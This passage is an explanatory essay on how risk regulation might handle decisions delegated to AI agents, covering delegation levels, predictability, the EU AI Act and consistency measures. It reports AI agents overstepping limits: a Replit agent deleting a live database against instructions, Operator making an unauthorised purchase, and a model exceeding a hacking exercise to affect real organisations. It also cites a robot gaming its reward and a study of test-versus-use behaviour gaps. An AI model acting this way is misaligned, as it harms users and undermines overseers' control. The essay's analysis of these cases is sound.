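# How Risk Regulation Should Handle Decisions Delegated to Unpredictable Machines

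## Delegated decisions and why unpredictability troubles regulators

Delegation means giving a machine authority to make and carry out decisions without a human approving each one. Banks and armed forces have long delegated some decisions to fairly simple machines. Software agents built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can also write code and operate other software) can do far more varied work, and not even their developers can list in advance everything they will do. Whether a government should permit a particular delegation depends on how predictable and reliable the system is. It also depends on how far people agree about the values at stake, because a society can accept more risk when its members broadly agree on what counts as harm.

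### From advice to action

A system that only advises leaves the last step to a person. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of British and European rules, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) hold that such advice does not change who is legally responsible. They reserve the term "full autonomy" for systems that make decisions and also put them into effect without human approval. This distinction is clearer in law than in practice. Reed and colleagues concede that people who sign off on a machine's suggestions may at some point stop exercising judgment and rubber-stamp them. A benefits agency could have an official's name on every refusal even though the machine was in effect making the decisions.

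*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sorts the arrangements by what the human still does. An operator uses the AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant hears the AI's recommendation and decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer watches the results while the system acts continuously within agreed limits. Strictly speaking, delegation begins only with the observer. Not every use will go that far, in Mills's view, but firms are already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Customers may follow. Research commissioned by the FCA found that a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million UK adults, were likely to use AI that acts by itself within pre-set goals, though they also worried about trust and control.

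Decisions vary greatly in how much a mistake matters and whether anyone could step in to stop it. Software that blocks a suspicious card payment has to act before a bank employee could review it, but the bank can usually correct an error with a phone call. Many of the older models that banks use to detect fraud had narrow tasks and, according to Mills, behaved predictably once in service. The software driving a taxi has just as little time to consult anyone, and its errors can kill people who never chose to ride in it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is in effect a driving test for such vehicles.

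Renewing a prescription is slower and mostly routine, since a doctor has already chosen the medicine. The danger is to the few patients whose health or other medicines have changed since the last visit. Deciding a benefits claim means applying contested rules to someone who may have no other income, so a wrong refusal can do harm long before an appeal corrects it.

Selecting a target in war is the gravest of these decisions, because nothing can undo a mistaken attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed states to agree limits on weapons that select their own targets. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, so the user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. It cites a count of 49 existing weapons of this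 kind, and at that time none of those in use attacked people without human authorisation. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that poor or biased data may cause newer military systems to produce unpredictable and harmful outcomes, including violations of international law.

### Who picks the goal and who picks the means

The ICRC uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to act without direct human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees and requires no intelligence; even a landmine has a little. An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, works out its own steps and acts on other systems to reach it. The useful question is which part of the decision the agent is free to make. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, the freedom to choose the aim, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. In their account,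 only the human user sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. In a self-driving taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination and the car chooses the route, the lane and when to brake.

The distinction comes from *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which sets three conditions for this freedom over means. The system must use information from its surroundings to generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes so that it keeps pursuing the objective. A thermostat does not meet these conditions, because it heats and cools at fixed thresholds whatever else changes. A self-driving car does, because it models how steering and braking affect its position and speed and adjusts its driving to the conditions on the road.

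The freedom to choose how to reach a goal makes agents useful, but it also causes many of their surprises. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recount how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes this openness in its definition of an agentic system, which generates its courses of action as it goes, in an environment that nobody has completely specified. A regulator therefore cannot approve an agent by reviewing a full list of what it might do.

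Ends and means are not fully separate, however. A bank that tells an agent to cut fraud losses has set a goal, but not a limit on how many honest customers the agent may lock out to meet it. Setting that limit involves choosing whose interests count, and Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may put the user's aims ahead of the interests of others, such as customers. A vaguer goal leaves more of these choices to the machine, as if they were only about means.

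### Predictability, reliability and explainability

Predictability is how well someone can say beforehand what a system will do in a given situation, including where it will fail. Reliability is how often the system does what it should over a stated range of situations. Explainability is how well someone can establish, usually afterwards, why the system did what it did. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) describes the ideal military AI as one that does what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Many systems have one of these three properties but lack the others.

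An assault dog can be reliable even though nobody can inspect its reasoning and it might always do something unexpected. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* counts such dogs, and human soldiers, as potentially very reliable.

Image recognition in self-driving cars can fail in predictable ways. Researchers showed that a few small stickers could make a system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An engineer who knows this can predict the mistake, but the system is still unreliable on such signs, and its output includes no reason for the reading.

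The ICRC also describes a simulated six-legged robot whose behaviour was explainable but not predictable. Its developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground, and it learned to flip over and walk on its elbows. The reward fully explains this behaviour, but it still came as a surprise and was not useful for making a robot that walks on its feet.

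The ICRC distinguishes two senses of "predictable". A system is predictable in the narrow sense if we know the process by which it works, and in the broad sense if we know what the outcome of using it will be. An anti-personnel landmine may be highly reliable and highly predictable in the narrow sense, because it goes off whenever anything over a certain weight presses on it. But whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. That uncertainty led to indiscriminate harm to civilians, and to the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. Machine learning reduces predictability in the narrow sense, because the developer no longer writes the rules and may not know what the system has learned.

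*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues against separating reliability from predictability, because nobody can call a system reliable in a situation where they cannot predict what it will do. Much of its disagreement with the ICRC is about definitions. The article uses "predictability" for a trained user's ability to predict how a device will behave, whereas the ICRC includes everything that follows from switching it on. Both accept that neither property belongs to the machine alone. For example, a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source does its job among military radars but will "predictably misbehave" near civilian transmitters, and the article blames the people who use it there.

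Regulators have good reason to distinguish predictability from reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability, but they point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose two systems each get one prescription renewal in a hundred wrong. If one system's errors all involve a single blood thinner, a pharmacist can check those requests and leave the rest alone. If the other system's errors could occur on any request, the pharmacist must check everything or let some mistakes through, and most of the benefit of delegating is lost. An average error rate also doesn't show how severe the errors are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic.

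### What regulators have to work with

Risk regulation consists of rules that aim to prevent, limit or spread possible harm from an activity, usually before the harm happens. The strictest tool is a ban, as with landmines. A licence lets an activity go ahead once an authority has approved the operator or the product; British law, for instance, forbids firms to provide certain financial services without authorisation. Standards set how well a system must perform, or how a firm must build and test it. Operating limits set where, how fast and how often the system may act, and with what powers, while supervision requires someone to watch it as it acts. In a trial, a regulator lets the system run for a limited time, in a limited place or with a limited number of users before deciding whether to allow wider use. Reporting duties require firms to disclose serious failures. Liability makes someone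 pay for harm that still happens, and insurance spreads that cost across many payers.

All of these work better when somebody can say what is likely to go wrong. A tester has to know which situations to test, and an insurer needs some idea of the odds. Those odds may be unknown because the system is new or because nobody has thought of the event.

### Three assumptions under strain

Reed and colleagues examined the rules for online platforms, data protection and British financial services, along with the European Union's AI Act. They found the same three assumptions in all four, and AI agents make each one harder to maintain.

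Regulators assume that a firm can assess and control the risks of its own activities, including those of the technology it buys. But when a bank installs a payment-blocking agent, one company has trained the underlying model and another has adapted it for finance. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it. The bank may never learn of weaknesses that its suppliers keep confidential or have not noticed. Other risks arise only from the combination of parts and stay hidden until the agent is in use. Under the rules, a firm can even benefit from monitoring the agent less, because close monitoring produces evidence of what the firm knew, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance.

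When the law prescribes an outcome, a firm has in principle either achieved it or failed, whatever it could have foreseen. Data protection authorities have taken roughly this line. Reed and colleagues find that the duty is less strict in practice. Regulators tend to go easier on firms that followed official guidance, and heavy penalties for an isolated failure are hard to justify because internal controls can only reduce risk. The duty is then close to one of due diligence, so what the firm could have foreseen matters again.

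The law also assumes that humans make and carry out decisions, which is why it can rely on phrases like "reasonable care". A judge can imagine being in an employee's position, and doctors can assess other doctors, but neither approach works for software. Reed and colleagues suggest that, for now, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A firm might argue that an agent is just another member of staff, whose conduct it has always been responsible for. Reed and colleagues respond that agents are less predictable than employees, because they do not reach decisions by the same mental processes and their tolerance for risk may differ from the firm's in ways that are hard to detect or correct. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it is stronger for general-purpose agents than for narrow systems, some of which are surely easier to predict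 than people.

The comparison with staff is weaker still when many agents are in use. Clerks in different banks tend to make different mistakes, whereas agents trained on overlapping data may all make the same one at the same time, which is known as correlated failure. Reed and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional, since bank runs are not planned, but agents can converge on the same behaviour faster and more completely. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals in financial firms personally accountable, assumes that humans make the decisions. Mills judges that it works while humans use AI as a tool, work alongside it or take its advice, but that without further guidance a gap could open once they only approve or observe. A regulator might then be unable to identify who was actually responsible.

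Regulators also expect firms to give reasons for their decisions and to explain their failures. An agent built on a language model will readily give an account of its reasoning, but Reed and colleagues caution that this account need not be true. The agent may also respond differently next time, so a supervisor can infer little from one breach about whether the service will repeat it.

The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and the way it then recovered debts from them did serious and lasting damage. In its defence, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the trouble lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, insisting that an organisation is responsible for deploying a decision-making system and using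 its output. A regulator can evidently assign responsibility without an explanation of what went wrong. Preventing the next failure is harder, because the people who must correct the system need that explanation.

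## Sorting the decision by what is unknown and what is disputed

Before choosing between a ban, a licence and a trial, a regulator needs to know which doubts more testing can settle and which disputes are about values. More testing can settle most doubts about a fraud filter with ten years of records, but it may settle few about an agent that chooses its own steps. Testing cannot settle how many wrongful refusals a benefits agency should accept to prevent one wrongful payment, because that is a dispute about values, and a regulator who mistakes it for a shortage of data will commission studies that cannot resolve it.

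### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Stirling (2010), drawing on years of work on science advice, argues in *Keep it complex* that experts too often reduce every gap in their knowledge to a measurable risk. Stirling instead proposes a matrix of four conditions, which *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes as differing in how much we know about the possible outcomes and about their likelihoods.

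Risk in the narrow sense means that we know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A bank with long records can estimate how often its filter will block an honest customer. Under uncertainty, we can list the outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. A taxi firm entering its first snowy city knows that its cars may skid but has no figures for how often. Under ignorance, there are outcomes that nobody has thought of. Stirling's example is the halogenated hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that seemed inert but turned out to be damaging the ozone layer.

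Stirling calls the remaining condition ambiguity. It covers disagreement over how to frame the options, benefits or harms, and most of it could more plainly be called "value disagreement". Two people may accept the same crash figures and still disagree, because one asks whether driverless taxis are safe and the other asks whether they are worse than today's drivers. Stirling cites work in rational choice theory to argue that analysis need not lead to a single best policy in such cases.

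Each condition calls for different methods. Ordinary risk assessment suits familiar dangers such as road accidents. For uncertainty, Stirling recommends comparing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios and using decision rules that don't require probabilities. When people disagree about values, analysts can use multicriteria mapping, in which participants score and weight the options and the analyst shows how the ranking changes with the weights. The best protection against ignorance is to prefer reversible choices and avoid relying entirely on one technology.

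Stirling's comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies shows why a regulator should not skip this step. The studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and their overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Yet many of the studies gave tiny ranges of error or none, so an official who read only one of those would have thought the matter settled.

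Officials may object that they need an answer, not a range of views. In one anecdote from Stirling, a developer of the method, civil servants told him that a map of expert opinion on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed it. Food-safety assessors already do part of this sorting routinely. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which sets out the European Food Safety Authority's approach, separates the uncertainties that assessors can quantify from those they cannot. Uncertainty about a poorly defined question is unquantifiable. For example, assessors cannot quantify their uncertainty about how many claims a system wrongly refused until someone settles what the benefit rules require.

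### Treating consent as a separate matter

Stirling's matrix places ambiguity where the likelihoods are fairly clear and only the outcomes are in dispute. But people can disagree about values however much or little they know. An older table by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accounts for this better, because it treats knowledge (certain or uncertain) and consent (complete or contested) as separate dimensions. They argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that nobody can calculate the total risk a society faces, so every society selects which dangers to guard against.

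Douglas and Wildavsky sort risk problems by whether knowledge is certain and whether people consent. When knowledge is certain and everyone consents, the problem is technical and the solution is calculation. When people agree on aims but lack knowledge, the solution is research. When they know the facts and still disagree, the only options are discussion or coercion. For problems with both poor knowledge and contested consent, Douglas and Wildavsky put only a question mark in place of a solution.

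Autonomous weapons belong in that last box, and Stirling's matrix has no obvious place for them. But the older table is too coarse about knowledge because it treats unknown odds and unimagined outcomes alike. Research can often estimate unknown odds, but is much less reliable at revealing outcomes nobody has thought to look for. A regulator can combine the strengths of both schemes by classifying the state of knowledge as risk, uncertainty or ignorance, and then asking separately whether people agree on the values.

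### Matching the response to the problem

In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) recommend a different regulatory strategy for each kind of problem. Complexity, where causes are many and hard to trace, calls for a science-based strategy. Uncertainty, where confidence in the estimates is low, calls for a precautionary one, and they include ignorance in this category. Value disagreement calls for a strategy based on discussion. Pesticide residues in food show why value disagreement is treated separately, since most analysts agree that the danger to health is extremely low, yet many people still demand strict rules.

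In *Inclusive Resilience*, Renn (2016) proposes involving more people as decisions become harder. Agency staff would handle routine problems and bring in outside experts for complex ones. An oil platform is complex, for instance, but engineers can model most routes to a major accident in advance. When uncertainty is high, those who stand to gain and those who might suffer should negotiate how much extra safety to require. Precaution can include containment, monitoring and substitution, and need not mean a ban. When values are in dispute, the wider public should take part, because the argument may not be about risk at all. Renn's example is "designer babies", where some people object to the goal itself as well as to the dangers.

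Sorting decisions this way is practical because a regulator does not have to convene a citizens' panel for every software update. Renn also expects the sorting to change as work proceeds, because experts who meet to discuss a complex risk may discover more uncertainty or disagreement than expected.

The scheme fits delegated decisions less well when small harms are repeated many times. Klinke and Renn sort risks into six classes with names from Greek myth, such as the Sword of Damocles for rare disasters like dam failures. They left out small accidents that claim many victims only because the activity is so common, giving car accidents as an example. Many delegated decisions do harm in this way. One wrongful refusal of benefits is a small event for a ministry, but the same software can repeat it thousands of times.

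Their Medusa class covers things that frighten the public although experts see little danger, such as electromagnetic fields. The recommended response includes building confidence, which assumes the public has misjudged the danger. But a claimant who objects to a machine deciding her case may have judged the risk correctly and still think the procedure is unfair.

### A map made for machines

Unlike these schemes, the one in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) was designed for handing decisions to software. It draws on Dhar's 25 years of building prediction systems for finance, healthcare, education and sports. One axis is predictability, by which Dhar means how much better than chance today's best systems can be expected to perform, which is closer to reliability. The other is the cost of each error. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", separates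 decisions fit for machines from those that people should keep, so a system must perform better as the cost of an error rises.

The slope comes from weighing the saving per decision against the expected cost of errors. Suppose delegation saves a firm £1 per decision. If each error costs £100, the firm gains as long as fewer than one decision in a hundred goes wrong, but if each error costs £1 million, the limit is one in a million.

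Dhar put high-frequency trading and online advertising below the line, but put diabetes prediction above it because the systems of the time made too many costly mistakes. Better data can move a decision towards automation, and heavier regulation can move it away by raising the cost of errors.

Dhar adds that a cut in liability lowers the cost per error. This is true for the firm but not for the injured pedestrian. In the arithmetic above, a law that made the firm pay for only half the harm would double the error rate it could afford without making the machine any safer. A regulator who uses the map must therefore count losses to everyone and also ask who bears them, because the total can look acceptable even when many people save a little at the expense of a few who suffer ruinous losses.

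The map also requires people to agree on what counts as an error. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. There is no agreed standard for judging whether its choices are correct, so nobody can calculate the error rate that Dhar's map needs. Dhar acknowledges that shifts in social values would change the map, but not that people might disagree about it at any given moment.

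The table below places the five cases on both maps. Dhar rated the predictability of card-fraud detection, driverless cars and fighter drones, and called errors by the cars and drones costly. The other entries in the final column are based on Dhar's definitions.

| Decision | State of knowledge | Dispute over values | Approach that follows | Place on Dhar's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Mostly risk, because banks have long records of fraud and false alarms | Slight, unless the blocks fall mainly on certain groups | Routine assessment by staff and experts | Fairly high predictability, low cost per error |
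| Driving a taxi | Risk for common collisions, uncertainty in new cities, ignorance about situations no car has met | Moderate, because pedestrians face a danger they did not choose | Expert testing, with precaution in new settings | Very high predictability, high cost per error |
| Renewing a prescription | Risk for stable patients, uncertainty for those whose health has changed | Slight, because most people agree on what a harmful renewal is | Expert review, with extra caution for changed patients | Probably high predictability, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine; cost low for most patients and very high for a few |
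| Deciding a benefits claim | Risk for payment errors that the agency can count | Strong, because people weigh wrongful refusals and wrongful payments differently | Public discussion before any delegation | No clear place until people agree on what an error is |
| Selecting a target in war | Uncertainty and ignorance, because enemies adapt and deceive | Very strong, including over whether a machine should ever decide | Precaution together with wide discussion | Fairly high predictability, high cost per error |

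The taxi and targeting decisions are fairly close together on Dhar's map. Dhar separates them mainly by saying that people tolerate more error in war than on suburban roads, which leaves open whether the civilians near the target share that tolerance. The benefits claim is among the easiest of the five cases to collect facts about, but more data would do little to resolve the dispute over it.

### Sorting by intended use in the European Union

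Legislators have mostly used a simpler criterion than either map. Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for a system depend chiefly on what its provider intends it to be used for. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that the Parliament's researchers have since updated, lists three tiers of risk in the original proposal: unacceptable, high and limited. The Act bans the practices in the unacceptable tier. Lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and those rules depend on a model's capabilities.

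Most of the demanding duties apply to the high-risk tier. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can enter it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a vehicle, that must already undergo an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears on a list that includes employment decisions and credit scoring, unless it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. Adding a human does not lower the tier because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement cannot change the system's purpose or area of use.

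The five cases get different results under this test. The Act's list includes decisions on eligibility for public benefits, but its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A taxi's driving software comes under the part of the test that covers products. The Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so it assigns no risk tier to the gravest of the five decisions.

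Intended use is a reasonable guide to how much is at stake, but it indicates little about how well anyone understands the system. For example, a simple scoring formula and a newly built agent belong to the same tier if both decide benefits claims.

Much of this does not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing other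 parts of the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that this kind of sorting suits tools with a fixed purpose. A provider can sell an agent as a general office assistant, and nobody can know beforehand whether a customer will use it to book rooms or to rank job applicants. If the provider's description determined the classification, agents with serious effects could escape the high-risk rules.

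The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity. But the guidelines are still in draft and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

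Even if the court agrees, the sorting will remain rough. A provider that says nothing about limits will have high-risk duties for an agent that most customers use for trivial tasks. A provider that excludes high-risk uses clearly and everywhere will avoid those duties, but a customer who ignores the exclusion may take them on. Suppose a benefits agency uses such an agent to decide claims. By changing the intended purpose, the agency becomes the "provider" in law. The original developer would normally have to share technical documents and known weaknesses, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty lapses if the developer clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The agency would then be responsible for a system it could not fully examine.

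An agent can also move into eligibility decisions that no official chose to automate. For example, if an official asks it to clear a backlog of letters, it may start ranking claimants as a step towards finishing the job.

### Courts or legislatures

Sorting may also determine who should write the rules. Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov (2019), in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, argue that courts should handle risky technologies and legislatures uncertain ones. They call a technology "risky" when we know what kinds of harm it can do, even if we don't yet know how often, and "uncertain" when it may do a kind of harm that nobody has foreseen, which is ignorance in Stirling's terms.

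They argue that people who sue bring facts to a judge at no cost to the court, whereas a parliament must pay someone to collect them. If a new engine sometimes explodes, lawsuits will gradually reveal the causes and the damage. Courts are worse at getting forecasts, because a claimant seeking £50,000 will not pay for a £100,000 study, however much society would gain from it.

Unforeseen harm is different because nobody can work out its costs and benefits. When the Curies discovered radium in 1898, no regulator could have calculated the risk of nuclear weapons. A society can only decide how much of the unknown it will put up with. Kołacz and colleagues regard that as a matter of preference, and elected legislatures exist to combine people's preferences.

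They test the argument on self-driving cars, which they call risky, and 3D printing, which they call uncertain. American judges first treated the car much like the horse, requiring drivers to look and listen at railway crossings. As accidents mounted, judges required drivers to stop as well. Legislatures took over once the rules had become numerous and needed a clear structure. With 3D-printed guns, legislators responded first, while judges were reluctant to balance free speech, public safety and the right to bear arms.

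The history is suggestive, but the argument depends on victims going to court and proving what happened. Kołacz and colleagues concede that an injured person may struggle to identify an error in a car's software, or to show that the defect existed when the car left the factory. A customer whose card payment fails has lost too little to sue, so courts would hear very few cases about faulty fraud filters. Civilians near a mistaken military strike will seldom reach a court. In every case, courts can draw lessons only after someone has been harmed. Britain passed a statute on self-driving vehicles in 2024 without waiting for such lessons.

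Benefits decisions do not fit neatly into the classification. The kinds of harm are familiar, so Kołacz and colleagues would call the technology risky and assign it to the courts. But the main dispute is over values, and they also say that legislatures are better at settling such disputes. They probably mean that judges should find out what went wrong in particular cases and elected bodies should decide what the public will tolerate, however the technology is classified.

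They also admit that nobody can reliably tell at the outset which technologies are risky and which are uncertain. They would let the legislature choose, and leave the matter to judges if it doesn't act. They believe this would produce fewer mistakes than having no framework, but they offer no measurement to support that belief.

Their choice between two institutions omits the specialist agency, which does most of this work. An agency can require firms to report failures, so it gets facts more cheaply than a parliament could and without waiting for a lawsuit. It can also commission forecasts that no single claimant would pay for. But it has no electoral mandate, so legislators must still decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable or whether a machine may choose whom to attack.

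## Finding out how predictable the system is

An assessor can check four things that determine how well anyone can foresee a system's failures: whether the same input leads to the same action, whether anyone can tell beforehand which cases the system will fail on, whether it behaves in use as it did in tests, and whether systems behave differently together than alone. Each needs its own measure, because a system can do well on one check and badly on another.

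| Check | Measure | Example: renewing prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same action | How often the result changes when an assessor repeats a case | Submit one patient's request twenty times |
| Failures known in advance | The share of failures that fall among flagged cases, and the failure rate in the rest | Flag patients whose health has changed, then count errors among the others |
| Tests carry over to use | The success rate in tests minus the rate on comparable real decisions | Compare errors on invented patients with errors at working pharmacies |
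| Same behaviour in groups | The failure rate together, compared with what the separate rates predict | Run the renewal agent with and without the pharmacy's ordering agent |

### Repeating the same case

Language models normally pick each word partly at random. Developers can often switch that randomness off, but some variation remains because computers round numbers, and the load on a shared server can affect the rounding. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request, under the same policy, on only three of five attempts.

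To calculate their measure, outcome consistency, an assessor runs each task several times, finds the proportion of successes p, calculates (2p − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If approval is the right answer, the refund agent has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04. An agent that always fails the same tasks and always succeeds at the rest scores 1, which makes sense here because its operator can find the tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it.

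Rabanser and colleagues applied this to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, involving web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Each model tried every task five times. Consistency was low across all the models, and an agent that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five attempts. From one run to the next, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, which complicates an audit even when the outcome is right.

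Accuracy rose over the two years as newer models came out, but a combined reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. A regulator therefore can't assume that an upgrade makes a system more predictable without repeating the check.

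Inputs that mean the same thing should also lead to the same action. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, some models' performance fell much more than others', though most handled simulated technical faults well. Two benefits claimants in the same circumstances will describe them differently, and an agent that is sensitive to wording could pay one and refuse the other.

Repeating a test also reveals conduct that a single run can miss. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had the same chance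 of this, an assessor would have had a 79% chance of missing it with one run and about a 31% chance with five. Rarer failures need many more runs to detect, so a reliability standard has to specify the number of runs.

### How much of the error is inconsistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of a model's error changes from run to run. They start from a standard statistical identity:

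error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Dividing variance by total error gives a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 all of its error comes from variance.

Two systems that each make about 100 errors in 1,000 benefits decisions have the same average reliability, but one can be more predictable than the other. If one always gets the same 100 claims wrong, its inconsistent share is 0. If the other has a one-in-ten chance of error on every claim, its inconsistent share, using squared error, is 0.9.

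Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science and general knowledge, software repair, and questions about safety. Inconsistency accounted for a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still markedly more inconsistent, although their accuracy was about the same.

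On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller inconsistent share than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The finding on length is probably more useful to a regulator, because a test made of short tasks will tend to understate how erratic an agent will be on a long one, such as clearing a month's backlog.

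Inconsistent error is easier to deal with in one respect, because repetition exposes it. Suppose the agency runs the second system three times on each claim and refers any disagreement to an official. If the runs are independent and the answer is yes or no, then out of 1,000 claims about 729 get three right answers, one gets three wrong answers, and 270 go to the official. The same procedure doesn't catch the first system's errors, because its three answers always agree. Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged o4-mini's answers. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. They add that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually cannot undo and try again. An agency could therefore use repeated runs for a letter, which it can hold until all three have finished, but not for a taxi's braking, which has to work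 the first time.

The models in this study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Most of the study's tasks also had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training goals suited those tasks well. They expect consistent error to dominate as models improve when developers specify the goal badly. For example, a bank that rewards its agent only for cutting fraud losses may get one that consistently locks out honest customers.

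### Flagging failures in advance

Consistency alone does not make a system predictable. Knowing which 100 claims the system got wrong last year helps predict its errors on new claims only if those 100 have something in common.

Suppose a system fails in 100 of 1,000 prescription renewals, and 90 of the failures are among the 150 patients whose health or medicines have changed since their last visit. The pharmacy can identify those patients from its records and send their requests to a human. The system then handles the other 850 and fails in 10 of them, or 1.2%.

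Suppose another system also fails on 100 of 1,000 requests, but its failures are scattered at random. Any 150 requests the pharmacy sends to a human will contain about 15 of the failures. That leaves about 85 failures in the remaining 850 requests, which is still 10%. To get down to 10 failures, the human would have to check about 900 requests. The two systems are equally reliable, but only the first is predictable enough for the pharmacy to divide the work between the system and a human.

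An assessor must fix the rule for flagging cases before seeing the results, then test it on new cases. Anyone who chooses the rule afterwards can find some set of 150 cases that contains most of the failures, even if the failures were random. The rule must also use only information available before the system acts.

Flags can come from the agent's own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues measure how useful that confidence is in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guesswork. If we treat the pharmacy's flags as low confidence and count ties as half, the first system scores about 0.92 on discrimination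 and the second 0.5.

A supplier can truthfully advertise good calibration for an agent whose confidence scores are useless for deciding which cases to send to humans. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request, and is right on 900 of 1,000, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not show which 100 are wrong. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, generally improved in customer service but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. A regulator should ask for both figures, and above all for the failure rate that remains after flagged cases go to humans.

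Confidence ratings can also come too late. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished the task, so a bank could use such a rating to stop a payment only if it held the payment until the rating arrived. Firms can avoid this problem by flagging cases by type. For example, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules in the customer-service tests, so a firm could require approval for every refund above a certain sum, whatever the agent's confidence.

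The measurements also left out deliberate attacks. Fraudsters and enemy forces look for failures that the flagging rule misses, so a rule that catches 90% of failures in ordinary use may catch far fewer once they have studied it.

### From the test to the job

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a study done at OpenAI of how well safety tests predict real use. The study looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. It compared success rates in tests with those on comparable decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests.

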